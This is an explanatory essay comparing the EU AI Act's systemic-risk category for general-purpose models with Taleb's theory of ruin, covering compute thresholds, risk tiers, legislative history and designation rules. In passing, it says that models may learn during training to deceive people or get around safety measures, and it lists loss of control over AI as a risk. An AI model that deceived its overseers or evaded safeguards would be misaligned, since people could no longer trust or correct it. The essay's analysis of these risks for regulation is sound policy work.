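# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and in Taleb's theory of ruin

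## What is being classified, and two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches duties to AI products mainly according to their use, with heavier duties for uses that could do more harm. It also classifies some whole models, regardless of their use, as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a theorist of probability and risk, uses "systemic" in a narrower and more severe sense. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves the word for harm that spreads through a connected system and leaves damage that nobody can repair.

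Suppose that a single language model ranks job applicants for one customer and tutors children for another. The same model could also help an attacker break into a hospital's network. The Act's use-based rules treat these cases differently. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. A tutor that only explains fractions may fall outside that list, and its provider then has to do little more than tell the child that the tutor is a machine. Nobody sells the model for attacking hospitals, so its instructions and sales material don't mention that use. The law could classify each use, classify the underlying model, or sort by something else, such as how far the harm would spread.

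### Model, system, use, technology and scale

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as its trained parameters and architecture. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. The architecture specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 its model was GPT-3.5.

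The Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Under the relevant recital (an explanatory passage that precedes a law's articles), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules for general-purpose models still apply after a company has built the model into a system. A hiring product can therefore involve two sets of duties, one for the company that trained the model and one for the company that sells the product.

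Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a problem lies in an AI model or in the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court found the fault in the app's own components, not in the underlying model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how its developer, OpenAI, had collected and processed the personal data behind GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model, which the remedy did not address. In academic papers and official documents, Sun and colleagues also counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models.

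Developers constantly revise their models and market the revisions under new names, so even counting something as "one model" requires a convention. The European Commission counts versions as one model if the same provider developed them from the same large pre-training run (the main early stage of training, on a very large body of data). It concedes that a better boundary is hard to draw for now.

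The Act defines a system's use through its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, ties that purpose to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A product's class therefore depends partly on what its provider writes about it, though the Act also takes account of misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

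*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses recruitment to show how a system and its model can be classified differently. A system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of what employers do with it. The underlying model may pose systemic risk before any employer has bought it, because during training it may acquire the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures. A systemic-risk model can therefore also be part of a product that has no high-risk use.

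A legislator could also classify a whole technology, such as language models or nuclear energy. Taleb and colleagues place all genetically modified organisms under strict precaution, but they judge nuclear energy by its scale. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts, because the possible damage is far less than global, and would switch to precaution if the quantity grew so large that the threat was no longer local. Scale is also a factor in the Act. Kierans and colleagues note that one criterion for the systemic-risk category is market impact, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model.

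### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output was from the right one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, so the total rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

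The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need less than twelve days. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission associates this lower threshold with models of about one billion parameters and allows exceptions above and below it.

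Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because developers, who must reserve the hardware well ahead, can estimate the total before training ends. But it measures the effort put into a model, and two models trained with the same compute can differ in what they do well, how many people use them and what those people connect them to.

### The legal category and Taleb's sense

The Act attributes systemic risk to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to qualify, though its provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale harms that providers of these models must address,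 including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers must assess and reduce these risks, but may sell the model while they do so.

Taleb and colleagues call a risk systemic when harm can spread beyond where it starts, and they are concerned with spreading harm that is also irreversible. When an action could cause such harm on the scale of a society or the planet, they place the burden of proof on its proponents, who must show with near-certainty that it is safe before anyone goes ahead. They apply this rule, ruin-based precaution, to a small set of extreme cases and leave everything else to ordinary risk management.

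Local harm stays where it starts and has a limit, though the limit may be high. Resilience's *Ruin is forever*, a plain-language account of the theory, gives the example of an explosion at a fireworks factory, which can be a disaster for the people nearby without setting off factories in other towns. Propagating harm spreads through links. Before the 2008 crash, financial firms had become so dependent on one another that a shock that might have stayed in one part of the system spread through all of it. Infectious disease spreads similarly, with travellers as the links.

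Ruin is an irreversible loss. A gambler who loses half a fortune can keep playing or earn more, but one who loses everything has to stop playing for good. In biology, the equivalent is extinction. Harm can be irreversible or spread widely without being both. A cold can go round a whole school and be gone in a month, while a house fire can destroy a family's only photographs without reaching the house next door.

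A fat tail is a pattern of outcomes in which one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has a fat tail, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people, but body weight does not, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Past records are a less reliable guide to the future when outcomes have fat tails. A few years of data are a good guide to next year's heart attacks, because no single day can account for most of them, but a poor guide to financial crises. Taleb and colleagues point out that the calm decades before 2008 misled people who relied on historical statistics.

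The legislators who wrote the Act were not trying to apply Taleb's theory. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, restates its aims as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. These aims require trade-offs, so the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Taleb and colleagues were writing about decisions for which they think this kind of weighing fails, and their cases were modified crops and nuclear power. If the Act's category misses ruin, that would not be a failure to do what the legislators intended, but the gap would still matter if AI could cause ruin and no other law dealt with it.

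### How the Act came to cover models

The category for models was a late addition. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the work of a US policy programme, trace it to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, which left lawmakers trying to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a framework for narrow ones. They were still negotiating over general-purpose models at the last minute. The main dates are these:

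- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the Act, with risk classes that depend on a system's intended purpose.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT while the proposal is still under negotiation.
- 13 June 2024: The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, sign the Act, according to the official record on EUR-Lex. It enters into force on 1 August.
- 2 August 2025: Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
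- 27 July 2026: The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had put forward in November 2025, enters into force, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's AI Office gains the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

The Omnibus left the definition of systemic risk unchanged but changed the order in which parts of the Act take effect. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. Although the Act began as a law about uses,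 it therefore binds developers of large models before its high-risk rules bind sellers of hiring software. The exception is models on the market before 2 August 2025, which have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

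### Four views and five disputed questions

There are four main views of what the law should classify. The first is that it should classify only uses, because the same model does good or harm depending on what people do with it. Defenders of model-level rules answer that some capabilities are dangerous in any product, so the law should apply to the developer before a customer has chosen a use. Taleb's theory implies that regulators should classify harms by whether they can spread and whether anyone could undo them. A fourth, structural view draws on the study of financial crises and places systemic risk in the connections between models and institutions. If many banks rely on one model, a single fault can affect them all on the same day.

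These views part on five questions:

- Does the Act's definition of systemic risk cover harm that has no upper limit?
- Does training compute pick out the models that could cause spreading harm?
- Has the harm from AI models so far stayed local, and how much would such a record prove if the tail is fat?
- Can regulators classify a general-purpose technology as a whole, or only use by use?
- Should a place in the highest class oblige a developer to manage the risk while selling the model, or to hold the model back until there is proof that it is safe?

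## The view that only uses should be classified

Supporters of this view want regulators to classify AI systems by what they are used for, whatever model is inside them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal took this approach, and the final Act's rules for AI systems still largely follow it. The Commission describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk.

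| Tier | Provisions | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Article 5 | Social scoring, "nudification" apps | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest ban |
| High-risk systems | Article 6, Annexes I and III | CV filtering, credit scoring, AI safety parts in medical devices | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Transparency duties | Article 50 | Chatbots, image generators | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on sale |
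| Everything else | None specific to the tier | Spam filters | None |

### From banned practices to spam filters

Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build face-recognition databases. The ninth ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nudification apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

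This newest ban depends on more than use. The European Union's amending regulation bars providers from offering a system intended to produce such material. It also bars them from offering a system without reasonable safeguards if its design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, even if they did not intend it. An ordinary image generator with no filters could therefore fall into the top tier because of what it can do. A company that merely uses the generator breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited images.

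The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. One covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI must be the product itself or one of its safety components, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

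The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* distinguish between uses within a single industry. A bank's system for scoring the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The list also covers systems built to influence how people vote, but not software that only organises a campaign's logistics.

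Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use training data that meets quality criteria, document the system and show that it complies before they sell it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

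Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring system before December 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged system afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Article 50 sets disclosure duties. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that it covers systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots. Their providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. These duties can also apply to high-risk products. Below this tier, the Act requires very little. The maker of a spam filter must support its staff's understanding of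 AI, as every provider must, but the filter needs no assessment or registration.

### How intended purpose decides the tier

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, puts the intended purpose before either annex. Providers state this purpose themselves, which gives them a reason to write their documents carefully. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies.

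The Commission has tried to limit this loophole. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, if a provider presents a system as useful in almost any context, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote such uses, according to the paragraph quoted in Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this paragraph as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects difficulty for the many providers who advertise one product for recruitment, legal research and public administration. However, foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of the intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk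 Under EU AI Act* (2026).

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still leave the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). The provider has to show that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
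- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Software that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table might therefore qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, even if a recruiter reviews the ranking. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished human work.

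A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or reliability. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies and don't need approval in advance. They must write down their reasoning before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

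### One model in four products

Suppose one company trains a language model and four customers build products on it: a CV screener, a medical triage tool, a chess coach and a spam filter.

The CV screener is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In a worked example of a system that matches jobseekers with vacancies, the European Commission rules out the Article 6(3) exemption because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. A screener that ranks people on their likely performance would also profile them.

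The triage tool is high-risk if it decides the order in which emergency patients receive care, because Annex III lists that use too. If the tool is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is also high-risk under Annex I, and its maker follows the assessment procedure in medical-device law. A tool that only helps a family doctor's receptionist book routine appointments falls under neither annex, unless device law covers it for some other reason.

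The chess coach is not on any list. If it talks to its users, its provider must tell them that it is a machine. If a school adopted the coach to grade pupils in a chess course, its tier would change for that use but not for sale to hobbyists, since Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions.

The spam filter is in the lowest tier. It does not talk with people or produce content, and the usual result of a mistake is a missed message.

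All four products contain the same parameters. If the model is large enough, its developer also has duties as the provider of a systemic-risk model, but those duties do not change the four tiers.

### Why harm depends on context

The example shows the main attraction of use-based rules, which is that they can treat a product whose errors could kill a patient more strictly than one whose errors could only lose a game of chess. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering also judges a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, the context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. A car that is safe on a dry suburban street may be dangerous on an icy motorway, and inspecting its software alone would not show which of these conditions it will meet.

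The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may simply mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The attachment does the damage, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including the marketing messages that customers legitimately want.

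Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same is true of biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, while the hardest steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent. Disinformation is another case, because true but misleading stories can persuade more people than false ones. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news accurately for someone who then added the misleading context. They conclude that most defences should be where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, this means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

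Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. They think their argument is weaker for accidents and bias. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse requests for it. Sexual images of adults are a harder case, because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. A developer can still refuse to generate any nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that restriction justified, unlike a refusal to write emails. The EU's newest ban reflects a similar judgement, since it makes providers responsible for foreseeable misuse that they could have prevented.

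In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the system or its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted some exceptions, so the two sides differ mainly over how many dangers resemble phishing and how many resemble child abuse images.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want outside experts to test whether models can automate a complete cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces, so that defenders have early warning. Such a test measures what a model can do before anyone has misused it, and a regulator could attach duties to the result. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, but it does not show that regulators should ignore what models can do. Their assessment that openly released models added little risk in cybersecurity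 dates from early 2024 and needs repeating as models improve.

Use-based rules also keep burdens in proportion to risk. The European Commission says that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and under use-based rules their makers have few duties. By contrast, Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal study of the Act, objects that it sorts models into only two groups, those that pose systemic risk and those that do not, and argues that this abandons the principle of matching duties to risk.

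Rules about uses can also outlast particular techniques. An employer could filter job applications with hand-written rules or a language model, and Annex III describes the task without naming either. The Omnibus added a list of system types, for the bodies that will assess high-risk products, that ranges from decades-old expert systems to AI agents. But lists of uses go out of date too. Legislators finished the original list of bans before nudification apps became a widespread problem, and they needed a new regulation to ban them.

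### ChatGPT and the negotiations of 2022 and 2023

A law that classifies AI systems by use depends on someone knowing what the use is. The provider of a hiring system knows, because it sells the product to recruiters. OpenAI, however, released ChatGPT to the public for writing, programming, translation and anything else users wanted to try, so ChatGPT had no single intended purpose. The developer of such a system cannot see most of how people use it. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can read the requests but cannot see what people do with the answers. If it publishes the parameters for anyone to download, it may not see the requests either.

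Under the 2021 proposal, regulators would have had two poor options for classifying a chatbot. They could have treated every high-risk use as intended, which would have made the provider responsible for hiring, policing, border control and all the rest. If they had instead treated none as intended, a personnel manager could have pasted two hundred CVs into a chatbot that nobody had assessed for recruitment.

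The Council had seen the problem before ChatGPT made it urgent. The negotiating text that member states agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Commission would first have had to adapt the requirements to such systems in a later act. Providers could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The text still classified systems by use, but it included uses that had not yet happened.

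The European Parliament's text of June 2023 moved further from the original design by placing duties directly on developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. These duties would have applied regardless of what customers later built. Before selling such a model, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

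France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, late in the negotiations over the final text. Two prominent companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were developing foundation models. In a joint paper, which TechInformed quotes from a Reuters report, the three governments insisted that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They said the inherent risks lay in the application of AI systems and opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models.

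France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", but The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the rules would have bound only the companies that signed up. Developers would still have had to write model cards, which describe how a model works and what its limits are. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that the Act could become a historic failure if it left out foundation models.

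The final Act included binding rules for general-purpose models despite the three governments' opposition. It has a separate chapter on these models, which includes the systemic-risk category. The European Parliament's research service now summarises the law as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. The Act kept codes, but as a way for developers to show that they comply with legal duties.

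Carey finds that the compromise left a gap between the two halves of the law. A system built on a systemic-risk model may be where the harm occurs, yet it can avoid close supervision if its use is not on the high-risk list. The chess coach in the earlier example could run on the most capable model available, and its provider would still only have to give users a notice. A defender of use-based rules would call that the right result, but it becomes a problem when the unlisted product is a general assistant that can also write software and operate other programs.

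### Duties on deployers, liability and sector regulators

Defenders of use-based rules can answer that the developer does not need to foresee every use if the law also binds the people who choose how to use the system. The Act already does this to some extent. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. An employer that adapted a chatbot to rank applicants would have to meet the requirements for hiring systems. Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and companies that use them to assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must first study the effects on people's fundamental rights.

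A company in this position may know its own use well but know little about the model. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give enough technical access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer who ignores that restriction bears full responsibility but has no right to the information needed to fulfil it.

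The duties on deployers also do not cover private use, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses an app at home to make nude images of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law, but the Act can restrict them only by regulating the company that supplied the app.

Another answer is liability. If people can sue for damage, companies have a reason to prevent it even where regulators have not foreseen the use. Kierans and colleagues record that the EU abandoned its planned directive on AI liability in early 2025. Injured people still have national law and the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies, not only users, to be responsible for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. They point out that nuclear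 operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures.

Sector regulators offer a more settled form of use-based control because they already know the products. The Omnibus expands their role by moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can lift requirements of the Act that duplicate equally protective sector rules. This suits products with one regulator and a known purpose, such as a robot arm or a heart monitor. A general assistant has no single sector. A medical regulator can examine it as a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator as an adviser, but neither is responsible for finding out what else the model can do.

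## The view that the model itself should be classified by its capabilities

Supporters of this view think the law should require developers to find out what a model can do before customers build on it. They also think how strictly the law regulates a model should depend on its capabilities, whatever its first customers want it for. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models largely takes this approach. *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the legislators' method and attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

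### The case for starting with the model

A model can have a capability before anyone has chosen a use for it. If it learns during training to find unknown flaws in software, it can do so as soon as training ends, and the instructions for use cannot remove that ability. Capability-based rules require the developer to look for dangerous abilities even if no customer has asked for them.

The timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not for systemic-risk models, as the European Commission explains in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

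Another argument is that one model can end up in thousands of products. If a thousand companies built on the same model and each had to check whether it could help someone make a pathogen, they would run a thousand sets of tests on the same parameters, and few of them would employ a biologist. The developer could run the tests once and share the results. Companies would still have to test whatever they added, such as access to a laboratory's ordering system.

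The developer also has the best access to the model. It can test the model before adding safeguards, inspect the training data and change the training if it finds a problem. A company that sends requests to the model over the internet sees only the answers. Developers sometimes give outsiders access for testing, and the AI Office can now demand it, but outsiders have no other way to test a model before release.

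Finally, the legislators expected the burden to fall on few companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, put the cost of training a model up to the compute threshold at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed such models. A company that can pay for the training can presumably pay for the testing too. The number of such models has grown since then. Carey puts it at about 25 in 2025, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

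### The three definitions

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

A model passes the European Commission's rough test for general-purpose models if its training compute exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes the test, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A weather model trained with the same compute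 fails the test and is not general-purpose either.

Narrow models therefore stay outside the systemic-risk class, however powerful they are in their own field. A model that could only design proteins would probably be outside it, even if some of those proteins were dangerous.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The European Commission likewise does not treat the required level as fixed. It asks whether a model is among the most advanced, although the words "match or exceed" in the definition, read literally, might cover only the leading model and its equals.

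Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

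*Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the classification rule, provides two routes by which a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first applies as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, without any official decision. The second applies if the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The compute threshold is part of the first route, and regulators don't have to prove that a model above it has high-impact capabilities.

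### Working out the training compute

For language models, a common estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model processes text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The computer performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

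Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, has more parameters in total but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. These are its active parameters, and the estimate counts only them. DeepSeek trained the model on about 14.8 trillion tokens:

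6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Both models are now old, and developers do not always publish the two figures outsiders need to repeat the calculation for a newer model.

The estimate covers only the main training run, but the legislators wanted the total to include other work that improves a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute for this other work as for the main run.

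Many combinations of model size and training data require the same amount of compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, while one with half as many parameters needs twice the data. One reason the European Commission gives for using compute is that it combines size and data in one number, so a single threshold is enough. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, convened a pool of outside experts on model classification between September 2024 and June 2025. One of the six reports that JRC (2025) lists from this work is about compute thresholds.

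A model below the threshold can still belong in the class. If DeepSeek-V3 had matched the most advanced models of its day, it would have met the first condition of Article 51 with a third of the threshold compute. For now, according to the European Commission, a developer has a duty to notify only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes large enough modifications to a model with high-impact capabilities. The developer of an unusually efficient model could therefore be subject to all the duties of the class without having to tell anyone that its model was in it.

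### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The duty can therefore arise before the model exists. The Commission wants developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week period, while a developer whose estimate is below it has to keep monitoring the total.

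In the notification, the provider states the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure would have been 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

A provider can argue in the same notification that its model should not be in the class. It has to supply the evidence, which can include scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), forecasts of scores for an unfinished model, and details of the architecture, data and training methods. To defeat the presumption, the arguments must "manifestly" call it into question. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Before the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider can see a draft of the decision, consult the file and respond.

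If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was wrong or seriously incomplete. The Commission can also bring the model back into the class later by designation.

A model stays in the class even if it has good safeguards. The European Commission says that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks after its developer has taken measures against them, and that the developer must keep assessing those risks. The measures count towards the duties that come with the classification. This seems right, because safeguards can fail, and people can remove them from a model whose parameters they have downloaded. If working safeguards took a model out of the class, its developer would no longer have to check that they still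 worked.

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model without a notification. If the provider should have reported the model, the Commission can fine the provider, whose duties date from when the model met the condition. If the provider did not have to report it, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. In the second case, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met in 2026.

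For these designations, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations of capabilities, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
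- its reach among businesses in the Union;
- the number of registered end-users.

Carey objects that the annex leaves unclear whether the Commission must weigh every criterion or may choose among them, and how much each one counts. The last two criteria also measure how widely people use a model rather than its capabilities. Recital 111 also treats reach as a possible ground for classification. A popular model with middling capabilities might therefore qualify, but its provider would have a good counterargument because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

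The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### The missing list and the 2023 threshold

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. A search in early December 2026 found no official list and no designation decision. The class may still contain models, because models enter by the first route without a decision.

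According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025. Mätzler reports that when the Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

The public knows less about how models are classified. A company choosing a model to build on cannot look up its class and has to ask the developer or estimate the compute itself. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German news site KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

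The Commission can change the thresholds through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the legislators. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when better algorithms get more out of the same compute. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. According to recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

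The threshold has not changed so far. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had led officials to consider changing it. Later that year MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to tell member states about an update that September. But in April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023.

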